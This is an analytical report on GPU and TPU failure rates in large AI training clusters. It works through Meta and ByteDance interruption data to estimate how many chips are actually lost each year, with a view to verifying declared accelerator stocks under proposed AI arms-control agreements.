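# Measured hardware failure rates of GPUs and TPUs in large training clusters

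## What counts as an accelerator failure, and how is a failure rate calculated?

An AI accelerator is a chip with its own memory, built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia; Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of accelerators, where some hardware malfunctions every few hours. A failure rate is the number of these events per accelerator per year. Engineers use it to decide how many spare servers to keep and how often to save a training run's progress.

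Failure rates also matter to arms-control researchers, because several proposals for regulating advanced AI depend on a reliable count of each country's accelerators. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers an agreement under which states would report the existence, location and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would keep data-centre chips in a few kinds of places, including facilities for eliminating chips. Under any such agreement, the declared number will fall as chips fail, but it would also fall if a government moved working chips to a hidden site and reported them as failed. If a country with 100,000 declared accelerators reports that 1,500 failed last year and were scrapped, an inspector has to judge whether that number is believable.

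### The attrition term

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium and plutonium, and a standard equation for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the stock that the books imply and the stock that a physical count finds. For chips, with the removals split in two, this becomes:

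U = (B + A − X − L) − E

Here B is the opening stock, A is additions from production and imports, X is chips shipped abroad, L is attrition (chips lost to failure, scrapping or accident), E is the closing stock that inspectors count, and U is the number of chips unaccounted for. If a government hides 1,000 chips, E falls by 1,000 and U rises by 1,000. If it also adds 1,000 false entries to L, U returns to its original value.

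In a plant that handles uranium as powder or gas, U is rarely zero, because nobody can measure such material exactly. At sites that hold countable items, the IAEA expects U to be zero and investigates any other value. Accelerators are countable items with serial numbers, so where production and trade records are good, much of the remaining uncertainty is in L. Nuclear accounting has several categories for such losses. One is for material that the operator has measured and permanently disposed of. Another, "retained waste", is for material that nobody can currently recover but that stays in storage. Dead GPUs kept in a cupboard would fit this description. A third category, "other loss", covers both accidents and theft.

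AI proposals treat L in different ways, and some ignore it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes a directory of chip owners that is updated when chips change hands or are damaged, with an investigation if one owner loses a large number of them. This would require a threshold for what counts as large. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is stricter, because it counts a broken chip as working until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction. Owners would have to present the broken chip for every loss counted in L, though the rule could do little about chips thrown away before the treaty began. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. They start from the 20.2 million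 produced, set aside the 15.7 million with a known owner, and guess that further tracing would leave about a million. They subtract nothing for attrition, so any dead chips among the untraced ones count as possibly hidden.

A site visit does not settle the matter either. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had staged non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped illegally to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore recommends that inspectors check that equipment runs, but a genuine GPU that has died would fail that check too.

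### What breaks in a node

Accelerators are usually installed eight to a server, called a node. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical node in two Meta clusters. It has two CPUs, eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, a switch that connects the GPUs to one another, and connections to a fast network that links the node to hundreds of others.

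Failures can occur in the GPU or in the hardware that supports it. The GPU's processor may have a circuit defect. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that share a package with the processor, can wear out or have a manufacturing defect, or a cosmic ray can corrupt a bit. The links between GPUs fail when a material or switch fails. A bad network card or cable disconnects the node from the rest of the job, a failed power supply can shut down every GPU in the server, and poor cooling makes working chips slow down or shut off.

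Replacing a cable, fan or power supply does not change the number of accelerators in the country, so it does not affect the material balance. Only the processor and its HBM are part of the accelerator itself. Because they share a package, a memory fault can mean discarding a working processor.

A symptom often has more than one possible cause. Kokolis and colleagues give the example of errors on the PCIe bus, which connects a GPU to the rest of its server. The likely cause is either a failed GPU or a poor electrical contact, and only a failed GPU may leave the country with one fewer chip.

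### One GPU from fault to scrap

Imagine a GPU, the fifth in its node, with one weak row of cells in its memory. The weak row is a *fault*, a physical defect, and it has no effect until a program uses that row. One afternoon a program does, and reads back wrong data. That is an *error*. The memory stores extra check bits that let the hardware repair a single wrong bit unaided, but this time two bits have flipped and it can only raise an alarm. (Some faults in the arithmetic circuits give wrong results with no alarm at all, which engineers call silent data corruption.)

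The alarm ends the program, and the training job stops. This is an *interruption*, a term that also covers jobs stopped by a software bug while all the hardware is working.

The operator resets the GPU, which then replaces the weak memory row with a spare (a repair called row remapping) and resumes running. So far the GPU has had a *recoverable failure*, which leaves the number of accelerators in the country unchanged.

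A year later more rows have gone bad, and the next remapping fails. At the Meta clusters a failed remapping counts as severe, so the scheduling software immediately takes the node out of service and restarts its jobs elsewhere. If no reset or software fix brings the GPU back, it has had a *permanent failure*, meaning that it can return to service only after physical repair, if at all. Kokolis and colleagues also use "permanent" for degraded hardware that a vendor must repair or replace, so some permanently failed units will work again.

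Next, a technician removes the GPU and installs another, which is a *replacement*. The node has eight working GPUs again, and the removed one goes to the vendor, who may repair it and return it to use. Only a *scrapping*, in which someone destroys the GPU or breaks it up for parts, permanently reduces the stock of accelerators.

This GPU would appear twice in a log of interruptions, once in a log of replacements and, if the vendor repairs it, not at all in a list of scrapped chips. An operator could truthfully publish the total from any of these records as its number of "GPU failures".

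### Annualised rates and mean time between failures

To compare clusters of different sizes, divide the events by the exposure, which is the number of accelerators multiplied by the years of observation:

annualised rate = events ÷ (accelerators × years)

The unit of exposure is the GPU-year, one GPU observed for one year. If 1,000 GPUs run for six months and operators replace ten, the exposure is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 GPU-years and the replacement rate is 10 ÷ 500 = 2% a year. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the inverse, operating time divided by events, which here is 50 GPU-years. The annualised rate is 8,760, the number of hours in a year, divided by the MTBF in hours.

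*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 50,000 hours, or about six years, for an Nvidia H100 GPU. The figure is based on the 419 unplanned interruptions that Meta recorded in 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 GPUs. Dividing the 8,760 hours in a year by 50,000 gives an annual failure rate of 17.5% (calculated).

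The H100's mean time between failures of 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, describes how often GPUs failed across a large cluster that Meta observed for 54 days. It doesn't show how long a single GPU lasts. For comparison, if one in a thousand thirty-year-olds dies each year, their "mean time between failures" is a thousand years, but none of them will live that long, because the death rate at thirty doesn't predict the rate at ninety. Meta's 54 days of data similarly can't show how often old GPUs fail. Epoch AI also cautions that new hardware usually fails more often during a break-in period, which it assumes Meta's cluster had passed.

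If every event permanently disabled a GPU and the rate stayed constant, half the GPUs would have failed after about four years (0.693 × 5.7) and 37% would still be running at 5.7 years, so even then 5.7 years would not be a GPU's lifespan.

More importantly, most of these events did not permanently disable any hardware. Meta's 419 interruptions include software bugs and network faults, and the same GPU can fail, recover and fail again. If the inspector read 17.5% as the share of accelerators permanently lost each year, he would wrongly accept a claim that 17,500 of his 100,000 had failed permanently in a year.

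### Why one failure stops the whole job

Operators publish interruptions because interruptions delay training. Large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every GPU uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and the GPUs then exchange results so that they all apply the same change. No GPU can start the next step until the exchange is complete. The largest models also have their parameters split across many GPUs, so losing one GPU means losing part of the model.

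When one GPU stops responding, the others wait for it. In PyTorch, a common training framework, the wait times out after several minutes and the job stops. The operator then restarts it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. Kokolis and colleagues point out that the GPU reporting the timeout may be working properly while another is stuck, perhaps still loading data. Counting failures by which GPU reported the timeout will therefore sometimes attribute them to the wrong one.

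Since any single GPU failure interrupts the job, the failure rates of the individual GPUs add up, and the expected time between interruptions is the MTBF divided by the number of GPUs. With an MTBF of 50,000 hours, that is about three hours for 16,384 GPUs (50,000 ÷ 16,384) and half an hour for 100,000. If failures are independent, a single GPU has a 99.95% chance of getting through a day without failing, while a job on 16,384 of them has a chance of about 1 in 2,600 (e^(−24 × 16,384 ÷ 50,000)). A cluster can have an interruption every three hours and still scrap almost no hardware.

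### How much a small count can prove

Permanent losses are much rarer than interruptions, so their counts tend to be small and chance affects them considerably. If failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a given period follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is then e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, where m is the expected number.

If an operator runs 500 GPUs for a year and three fail permanently, the best estimate of the failure rate is 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6% a year. The 95% confidence interval covers the expected numbers of failures that could plausibly have led to three. The lower limit is 0.62, at which three or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is 8.77, at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 500 GPU-years gives an interval from 0.12% to 1.75% a year.

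Three failures in 500 GPU-years are consistent with annual failure rates from about 0.12% to 1.75%, a fourteenfold range. For a stock of 100,000 accelerators, that is about 120 to 1,750 dead chips a year, which includes the declared 1,500. With ten times the data and the same rate, 30 failures in 5,000 GPU-years, the interval narrows to between 0.40% and 0.86%, and 1,500 falls well outside it. Seeing no failures does not prove that the rate is zero. After 500 GPU-years without a failure, rates up to about 0.6% remain plausible, using the rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit is three divided by the exposure.

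Real failures are less steady and less independent than the Poisson interval assumes. On the larger of the two Meta clusters studied by Kokolis and colleagues, the failure rate ranged from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand node-days (one node running for one day) within about a year, and a handful of nodes caused much of one spike in network-link failures. A bad production batch or a faulty driver affects many GPUs at once. The Poisson interval is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty in a failure count.

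### Three questions for any published figure

A failure rate depends partly on which events are counted as failures. For a job on 16,384 GPUs, Epoch AI arrives at a failure every three hours, and Kokolis and colleagues project one every 1.8 hours. The clusters and chips differ, but the events counted also differ. Epoch AI's figure is based on every unplanned interruption of a single run, while Kokolis and colleagues count jobs that ended when a node failed or when a critical health check gave warning at about the same time. Even within one cluster, the count depends on what the health checks can detect. When Meta's engineers added a new check, the apparent failure rate tended to rise because they could now see a kind of failure that had probably been there all along.

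Calculating a confidence interval for a failure rate requires knowing how many chips were observed and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre with a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. That is roughly five GPUs a year (0.0045 × 1,056), so the rate would be much less certain if the study ran for six months than if it ran for three years.

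A replacement rate records only that those five or so GPUs a year were removed from their servers. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), which draws on experience with a large computing fleet, reports that most swapped chips never get a full diagnosis because replacing them is more practical for the business. A returned chip may be dead, repairable, or healthy with a dirty connector, and an inspector has no good reason to count it under L until someone finds out which.

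## How often did hardware interrupt Meta's training runs?

Meta has published interruption counts for the GPUs that trained its Llama 3.1 language model in 2024, two older research clusters, and a later run on about 32,000 GPUs. The overall rates work out to between about 10% and 30% per GPU-year. Separating the interruptions by type gives a much lower rate for the GPUs themselves, but even that rate does not show how many chips were scrapped.

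### The Llama 3 run

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, part of a cluster of about 24,000. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, nearly eight a day. Software handled almost all of them, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

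Those three interventions were times when people had to recover the job manually, not three permanent GPU failures. An automatic restart on spare hardware looks the same whether the replaced GPU needs a reset or has failed permanently.

Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days amounts to 16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 = 2,424 GPU-years, so the interruption rate for all causes is 419 ÷ 2,424 = 17.3% per GPU-year (calculated). If failures were independent, the 95% interval would be 15.7% to 19.0%.

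Meta sorted the 419 interruptions by cause, and 268 of them fall in its GPU category:

| Cause within the GPU category | Interruptions | Rate per GPU-year (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Faulty GPU" | 148 | 6.1% |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 72 | 3.0% |
| SRAM, the small fast memory inside the processor | 19 | 0.8% |
| The GPU's system processor | 17 | 0.7% |
| Silent data corruption (SDC) | 6 | 0.2% |
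| Thermal interface and sensors | 6 | 0.2% |
| All GPU causes | 268 | 11.1% |

Of the remaining 151 interruptions, software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables caused 35, and unplanned maintenance of individual servers caused 32. Another 21 came from other server parts, such as network cards and power supplies. Seven were timeouts with no known cause, and two came from an outside service the job depended on.

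The label "Faulty GPU" identifies the suspected component, not whether the failure was permanent. Some of those 148 events may have ended with a reset and others with the GPU being returned to the vendor, and one bad GPU may account for several events.

### A row that does not add up

The "Faulty GPU" row also contains a mistake. It lists 148 events, which is 35.3% of 419, but Meta printed 30.1%, which would be about 126 events.

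The count is probably right, because the table's counts add up to exactly 419, while its printed percentages add up to only 94.9%. However, Meta's text gives the GPU share of interruptions as 58.7%, which matches the printed percentages and not the counts (268 ÷ 419 is 64.0%). That figure may just be the sum of the GPU entries in the percentage column.

If the true number is 126, the "Faulty GPU" rate is 5.2% per GPU-year instead of 6.1%, and the rate for the whole GPU category is 10.1% (246 ÷ 2,424) instead of 11.1%. The difference matters little compared with the uncertainty from chance, since the 95% interval for the "Faulty GPU" rate based on 148 events runs from 5.2% to 7.2%.

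Sources differ more on the share of interruptions that Meta attributes to hardware, so the counts are a better starting point for calculating a rate. Meta originally attributed 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which describes a simulator of cluster failures, applies the 78% to all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. An engineering post by Meta (2025) gives "over 66%" for failures in components such as GPU memory and network switches. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, a slide deck by Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), gives "more than 70%", which is roughly the original number of hardware interruptions divided by all 466 interruptions (0.78 × 419 ÷ 466 = 70%).

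### What Epoch AI did with the number

Epoch AI took its mean time between failures (MTBF) of 50,000 hours from this run because manufacturers rarely disclose failure rates and small clusters have too few failures to measure a rate. The figure includes all 419 interruptions, so each of the 54 software bugs counts as an H100 failure. Epoch AI points out that software bugs do not become more common as a cluster grows. Counting only the GPU category gives an MTBF of about 79,000 hours (21.2 million GPU-hours ÷ 268, calculated).

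The overcount does not undermine Epoch AI's conclusion that failures won't stop training runs from growing, because a lower failure rate would make them less of an obstacle. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 nodes, with 20 node failures an hour. It finds that 480 spare nodes would be enough if replacing a failed node takes a full day.

The same failure rate greatly overstates how many nodes are permanently lost. Twenty failures an hour is 175,200 a year, so if every failure destroyed a node, the operator would lose more nodes in a year than it owns. The small reserve is enough only because failed nodes return to service or are replaced.

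Epoch AI's assumption that the cluster had passed its break-in period may also be wrong. A slide by Rabinovitsj in *Resilient AI*, a presentation on Meta's systems, reads, "We were early adopters and saw more early failures." If that applies to the Llama 3 cluster, 17.3% is too high for a cluster past that period.

### Two research clusters

Kokolis and colleagues studied two Meta research clusters for 11 months, one with about 16,000 A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100) and one with about 8,000. Many researchers used these clusters for jobs of all sizes, whereas the Llama 3 cluster ran one very large job. The larger research cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days, and the smaller one had 2.34.

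With eight GPUs in a node, the conversion to GPU-years is:

6.50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 8 × 365 = 29.7% per GPU-year

2.34 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 8 × 365 = 10.7% per GPU-year

Meta used the same model of GPU in both clusters, but the larger cluster's rate was nearly three times the smaller one's. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may explain the difference, since GPUs in the larger cluster were also replaced more often. An inspector with data from only one cluster could not tell how unusual its rate was.

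Within the larger cluster, the rate varied even more over time, from 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, or 11% to 80% per GPU-year (calculated). Some of that variation came from newly added health checks, so a government could truthfully attribute a sudden rise in reported failures to better monitoring. A matching rise in *scrapped* chips would need another explanation, because better monitoring doesn't break GPUs.

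### Lemon nodes

Some servers repeatedly cause jobs to fail, although standard health checks and repairs find nothing conclusive. Kokolis and colleagues call these "lemon nodes". The operators identified them from their history, using signs such as how often a node had failed, how many repair tickets it had and how often users had asked to avoid it. After the operators began removing lemon nodes, the share of large jobs (512 GPUs or more) that failed dropped from 14% to 4%.

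Pattabiraman and colleagues build the same pattern into their simulator. They separate random failures, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, from systematic ones, which recur in the same server because of a manufacturing flaw, wear or a bad configuration. A small proportion of servers cause most of the systematic failures, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. After a failure, the server goes through automated tests and repair, and if those don't fix it, a technician takes over. If the server keeps failing, the operator can retire it from the cluster.

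Operators sometimes return a server to work without fixing its fault, and it fails again and adds another event to the log. They also sometimes misread a healthy server's failures and retire it. Even when a retired server is faulty, the fault may be in a memory module, a cable socket or one of its eight GPUs, so counting eight lost GPUs for every retired server would usually be far too many.

Lemons also make the interruption count a less reliable measure of how many GPUs are bad. A single GPU that fails every three days would cause 18 interruptions in a 54-day run if the operator left it in place, but only one if the operator removed it after the first failure.

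### A later run on 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recurring Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The job may be the run for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained on 32,000 H100s, according to Quirk and colleagues.

With eight GPUs to a server, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days equals 10.5% per GPU-year (calculated: 2.3 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 8 × 365), well below the 17.3% of the Llama 3 run. The table of causes lists 678 interruptions. At the stated rate, that many would occur over 294,783 server-days, or about 6,460 GPU-years, which a job of this size would reach in about ten weeks. The rates by cause below all use this implied total of GPU-years.

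| Cause | Interruptions | Rate per GPU-year (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 155 | 2.4% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 1.9% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 0.9% |
| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 0.8% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 0.7% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 0.6% |
| Kernel faults | 39 | 0.6% |
| System reboots | 38 | 0.6% |
| Numerical errors and SDC | 37 | 0.6% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 0.6% |
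| Solid-state drives | 30 | 0.5% |
| All others | 20 | 0.3% |

HBM is now the most common hardware cause of interruptions, as Salpekar and colleagues note, because the annual rate of interruptions from faulty GPUs, previously the most common cause, fell from 6.1% to 0.8% per GPU. HBM interruptions did not become more frequent per GPU. Their annual rate was 3.0% in the Llama 3 run and 2.4% here, a difference small enough to be chance.

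Salpekar and colleagues credit that fall to fixes for particular kinds of failure and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Both reduce interruptions, but a fix keeps a GPU in service, while isolation removes it. An isolated GPU that can't be repaired counts as attrition, so the interruption rate can fall even as the number of discarded chips rises.

GPU-related interruptions became rarer by somewhere between a quarter and two thirds, a drop that the change of labels can't fully explain. The range is wide because some of the new categories are ambiguous. Some PCIe problems came from GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors, kernel faults may have started in hardware or software, and the timeouts could have had any cause. The rows that clearly match Meta's earlier GPU category (HBM, compute, SRAM, thermal and SDC) contain 251 events, or 3.9% per GPU-year. Adding every PCIe, timeout,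 kernel, reboot and unknown event brings the total to 518, or 8.0%, which is still below the earlier 11.1%.

Engineers traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and SDC to just seven servers. If each server had one bad GPU, the annual rate of affected GPUs was about 0.11% (7 ÷ 6,460), a fifth of the rate of interruptions. Counting servers instead of interruptions also increases the statistical uncertainty. The 95% interval for 37 independent events would be 26 to 51, a factor of two, but for seven bad servers it is 2.8 to 14.4, a factor of five. The other rows of the table may also include units that failed repeatedly, but Salpekar and colleagues give only the number of events for those rows.

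### Why every 18 minutes?

To motivate their method for training on 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues write that a failure occurs every 18 minutes at that scale. That is 80 failures a day, or 29.2% per GPU-year (80 × 365 ÷ 100,000, calculated). This is much higher than the rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs, which was 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At the measured rate, 100,000 GPUs (12,500 servers) would have about 29 failures a day, or one every 50 minutes.

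The larger job's failure rate per GPU is 2.8 times as high, although failures should increase only in proportion to a job's size. The paper describes the 18-minute figure as an estimate from the company's studies in one place and as production data in another. The figure cannot come from the main full-scale experiment, a single short test on 98,000 GPUs in which the team deliberately shut down one group of GPUs to see how the rest would recover.

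Salpekar and colleagues may have taken their estimate of a failure every 18 minutes from the larger research cluster, which used older A100s. Their estimate equals 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day. That cluster had 6.50, which at 100,000 GPUs gives a failure every 17.7 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not cite Kokolis and colleagues, so this is a guess. Alternatively, Meta's first jobs near 100,000 GPUs may have run on new hardware with many early faults, or very large jobs may have problems in the network between buildings that smaller jobs avoid.

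The paper's argument depends heavily on which failure rate is used. If an ordinary restart takes ten minutes, a failure every 18 minutes leaves 44% of the time for training. A failure every 50 minutes would leave 80% (40 ÷ 50, calculated), the same share that Salpekar and colleagues expect from their new method at the higher failure rate. The new method would still help at the lower rate, but ordinary restarts would look workable without it.

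### Newer figures from Meta

In their 2026 slides, Quirk and colleagues give parameters for a newer Meta design with 72 GPUs per rack, in 36 trays of two. Each tray has a mean time between failures of 20,000 hours. Rack-level failures are counted separately and occur every 10,000 hours on average. Each rack would therefore have 15.8 tray failures and 0.9 rack-level failures a year, or 16.6 ÷ 72 = 23.1% per GPU-year (calculated). In the full cluster of 1,024 racks and 73,728 GPUs, a tray or rack would fail about every 31 minutes.

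These figures are inputs to a planning model, and a planner has reason to choose cautious values. The rate also counts a tray or rack failure as one event, although a tray failure takes two GPUs out of service and a rack failure may take out 72.

The most useful number on the slides for estimating attrition is the average repair time of 24 hours. At any moment, about 0.12% of trays and 0.24% of racks would be out of service (24 ÷ 20,000 and 24 ÷ 10,000), or about 265 GPUs in the whole cluster. A day is long enough to either reset a tray or replace a part, so an inspector can't tell from the repair time whether a repaired tray still has the same GPUs.

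Meta has also begun to train on AMD GPUs. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* that the training-failure rate of AMD's MI350X has more than halved from its peak and is approaching that of Meta's Nvidia GPUs. This relative trend can't be converted into an annual rate, but it is consistent with new hardware failing more often at first. Meta tracks the rate of hardware swaps for these machines separately from the rate of training failures, so it evidently has numbers much closer to attrition than the ones it usually publishes.

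### The rates side by side

All the rates in the last column are calculations from the published figures, with eight GPUs per server where the source counts servers.

| Source and machines | Events counted | Published figure | Rate per GPU-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | All unexpected interruptions | 419 in 54 days | 17.3% |
| Llama 3 run | GPU category | 268 (or 246) | 11.1% (or 10.1%) |
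| Llama 3 run | "Faulty GPU" | 148 (or 126) | 6.1% (or 5.2%) |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger A100 cluster | Job failures linked to a node | 6.50 per 1,000 node-days | 29.7% |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller A100 cluster | Job failures linked to a node | 2.34 per 1,000 node-days | 10.7% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | All unexpected interruptions | 2.3 per 1,000 server-days | 10.5% |
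| Same run | GPU-related causes | 251 to 518 of 678 | 3.9% to 8.0% |
| Same run | Faulty GPU compute | 50 of 678 | 0.8% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | Failures, basis unclear | One every 18 minutes | 29.2% |
| Quirk and colleagues, 72-GPU racks | Tray and rack failures, planning values | 20,000 and 10,000 hours | 23.1% |

The two rows for all unexpected interruptions are the fairest comparison because Meta used much the same method for both. The research clusters' narrower count should give lower rates, but the larger research cluster has the highest measured rate in the table.

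### Failures outside the count

An interruption count covers GPUs only while they are working on a job, so it leaves out those that fail in storage, in a repair queue or while waiting as spares. Spares can be a sizeable part of the stock. In the arrangement that Quirk and colleagues found most productive, eight of the 72 GPUs in every rack are spares. The Llama 3 run used about two thirds of its cluster, and its log has no entries for failures among the remaining GPUs.

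Many of the worst chips are removed before they run a job. If an operator buys 1,000 GPUs, rejects 20 during acceptance tests, and has one of the remaining 980 fail permanently in its first year, the permanent failure rate calculated from the training log would be 0.1%. The country may have lost 21 chips, though, depending on what the vendor does with the 20 rejects. Health checks between jobs also lower the measured rate, because they remove weak GPUs before they can interrupt a job.

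For this reason an interruption rate is not a strict upper limit on attrition, even though it normally lies far above it.

It can also be hard to identify the broken part. Meta warns that the complexity of the network can lead engineers to blame the wrong component. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in test jobs, Meta's software identified the responsible server 97.8% of the time. But a server has eight GPUs and many other parts, and the training team can resume work as soon as it has a replacement server. The repair shop records what was wrong with the old server and whether its GPUs ever worked again.

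## What have ByteDance and Alibaba reported?

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, have described how they keep training jobs running on thousands of Nvidia GPUs. Their papers give more detail than Meta's about what happens to a machine after a fault. Two ByteDance jobs had about 5 and 9 machine removals per 100 GPU-years, but some of the removed machines were healthy. Neither company reports how many GPUs it scrapped.

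### A hundred restarts

*MegaScale* (2024) describes the system ByteDance used to train a language model on more than 10,000 GPUs for several weeks. The job restarted over 100 times. Software automatically found and fixed more than 90% of the faults, and engineers tracked down the rest. Detecting a failure and running the diagnostic tests took less than ten minutes on average. The paper's figure of 12,288 GPUs comes from a separate speed test, so it should not be used with the restart count to calculate a failure rate.

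"Several weeks" is too vague to calculate a single rate. If the run lasted three weeks, 100 restarts on 10,000 GPUs works out to 17.4% per GPU-year (100 ÷ 575 GPU-years). If it lasted eight weeks, the rate is 6.5% (100 ÷ 1,534 GPU-years). Meta's rates for its two large runs, 17.3% and 10.5%, fall within that range.

During training, each node regularly sends short status messages. If a node reports an error or stops sending them, the software pauses the job and runs quick tests on every node. It then blocks the nodes that fail and replaces each with a healthy one.

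ByteDance also removed nodes that had passed its tests but ran slowly. About 0.5% of machines were much slower than the rest, and some took roughly 10% longer to do the same calculations, which held up every other machine. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, 0.5% is about six nodes, or 50 GPUs (calculated, with eight GPUs per node). Those GPUs still worked and could have done less demanding jobs.

### Many incidents, no fleet size

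*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system called ByteRobust. Over three months, it recorded 55,365 incidents (the sum of the published counts) in 778,135 training jobs.

| Incident | Count | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| CPU overload | 6,095 | 11.0% |
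| CPU out of memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| InfiniBand (network) error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| GPU memory error | 188 | 0.3% |
| Invalid number ("NaN") in the training results | 148 | 0.3% |
| GPU unavailable | 76 | 0.1% |
| All others | 6,636 | 12.0% |

CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. A CUDA error can come from a broken GPU or from a bug in the program. Wan and colleagues traced 62 cases of one such error, an illegal memory access, in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Users' code caused 41 of the cases. The other 21 came from the infrastructure, which includes system software as well as hardware.

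Treating all 19,968 CUDA errors as GPU failures would therefore greatly overcount them, but counting only the 264 incidents labelled as GPU memory errors or unavailable GPUs would probably miss some broken GPUs.

Neither number can be converted into a rate per GPU, because ByteDance does not say how many GPUs ran these jobs. The number of jobs doesn't help, since one job might use eight GPUs for an hour and another 9,600 GPUs for three months. If each of the 76 "GPU unavailable" incidents was a different GPU that had failed permanently, a fleet of 50,000 GPUs would have a loss rate of 0.6% a year, based on 12,500 GPU-years of exposure. For a fleet of 500,000, the rate would be 0.06%. An inspector who knew the declared size of the fleet could do the same calculation.

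### What fixed the largest jobs

Wan and colleagues report how ByteDance resolved failures in 19 jobs that each ran on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing machines flagged by real-time checks resolved 32.5% of the failures, retrying resolved 22.7%, and undoing recent code changes resolved 9.2%. Another 1.2% needed a slower method, in which the system reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines until it identifies the faulty machine.

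These shares add up to about 66%. The remaining third probably includes machines removed after longer tests, so the share of failures that ended with a removal is probably higher than 32.5%. The 22.7% that went away on a second try are the clearest recoverable failures, because the job resumed on the same hardware.

Restart counts are an especially poor guide to hardware failures when engineers are still changing the code. One ByteDance job on about 1,000 GPUs had 28 runs in ten days. That is 27 restarts in 27.4 GPU-years, or nearly 100% per GPU-year (calculated), but the count includes restarts that engineers chose to make.

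Two training jobs have counts detailed enough to calculate a failure rate. ByteDance ran both on a cluster of 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, with eight in each machine. One job trained a conventional "dense" model for three months. The other ran for a month and trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
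| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure (calculated) | 2,400 GPU-years | 800 GPU-years |
| Incidents ending in removal after a clear error | 128 | 71 |
| Incidents ending in group removal after a hang or slowdown | 15 | 9 |
| Incidents fixed by undoing code changes | 12 | 14 |
| Planned changes to code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Removals after a clear error, per GPU-year (calculated) | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| All unplanned incidents, per GPU-year (calculated) | 6.5% | 11.8% |

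The rates for all unplanned incidents are somewhat below Meta's 10.5% and 17.3%, though the two companies may not have counted the same events.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two jobs. The 95% intervals for removals after a clear error are 4.4% to 6.3% for the dense model and 6.9% to 11.2% for the mixture-of-experts model. Wan and colleagues say that the mixture-of-experts model needed a lot of custom code, which made rollbacks and manual restarts more likely. The custom code explains the extra machine removals less well, unless the checks sometimes flagged a machine when the fault was in the software.

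Even the lower rate, 5.3%, counts removed machines and not dead GPUs.

### Removing healthy machines on purpose

Some failures produce no error message. The job stops making progress, and because the machines wait for one another, many healthy ones look stuck too. To narrow down which machines may be at fault, ByteRobust collects a stack trace (a list of the functions in progress) from every training process. Most of the traces match. The system flags the machines with unusual traces as possibly faulty and looks for a group that they all belong to.

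This is often a pipeline group, in which each machine holds different layers of the model and passes its results to the next. ByteRobust then removes the whole group without identifying which machine is faulty. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, a group might have eight machines, and usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept removing the six or seven healthy machines because setting aside 64 GPUs wastes far less computing time than leaving 9,600 idle during a search.

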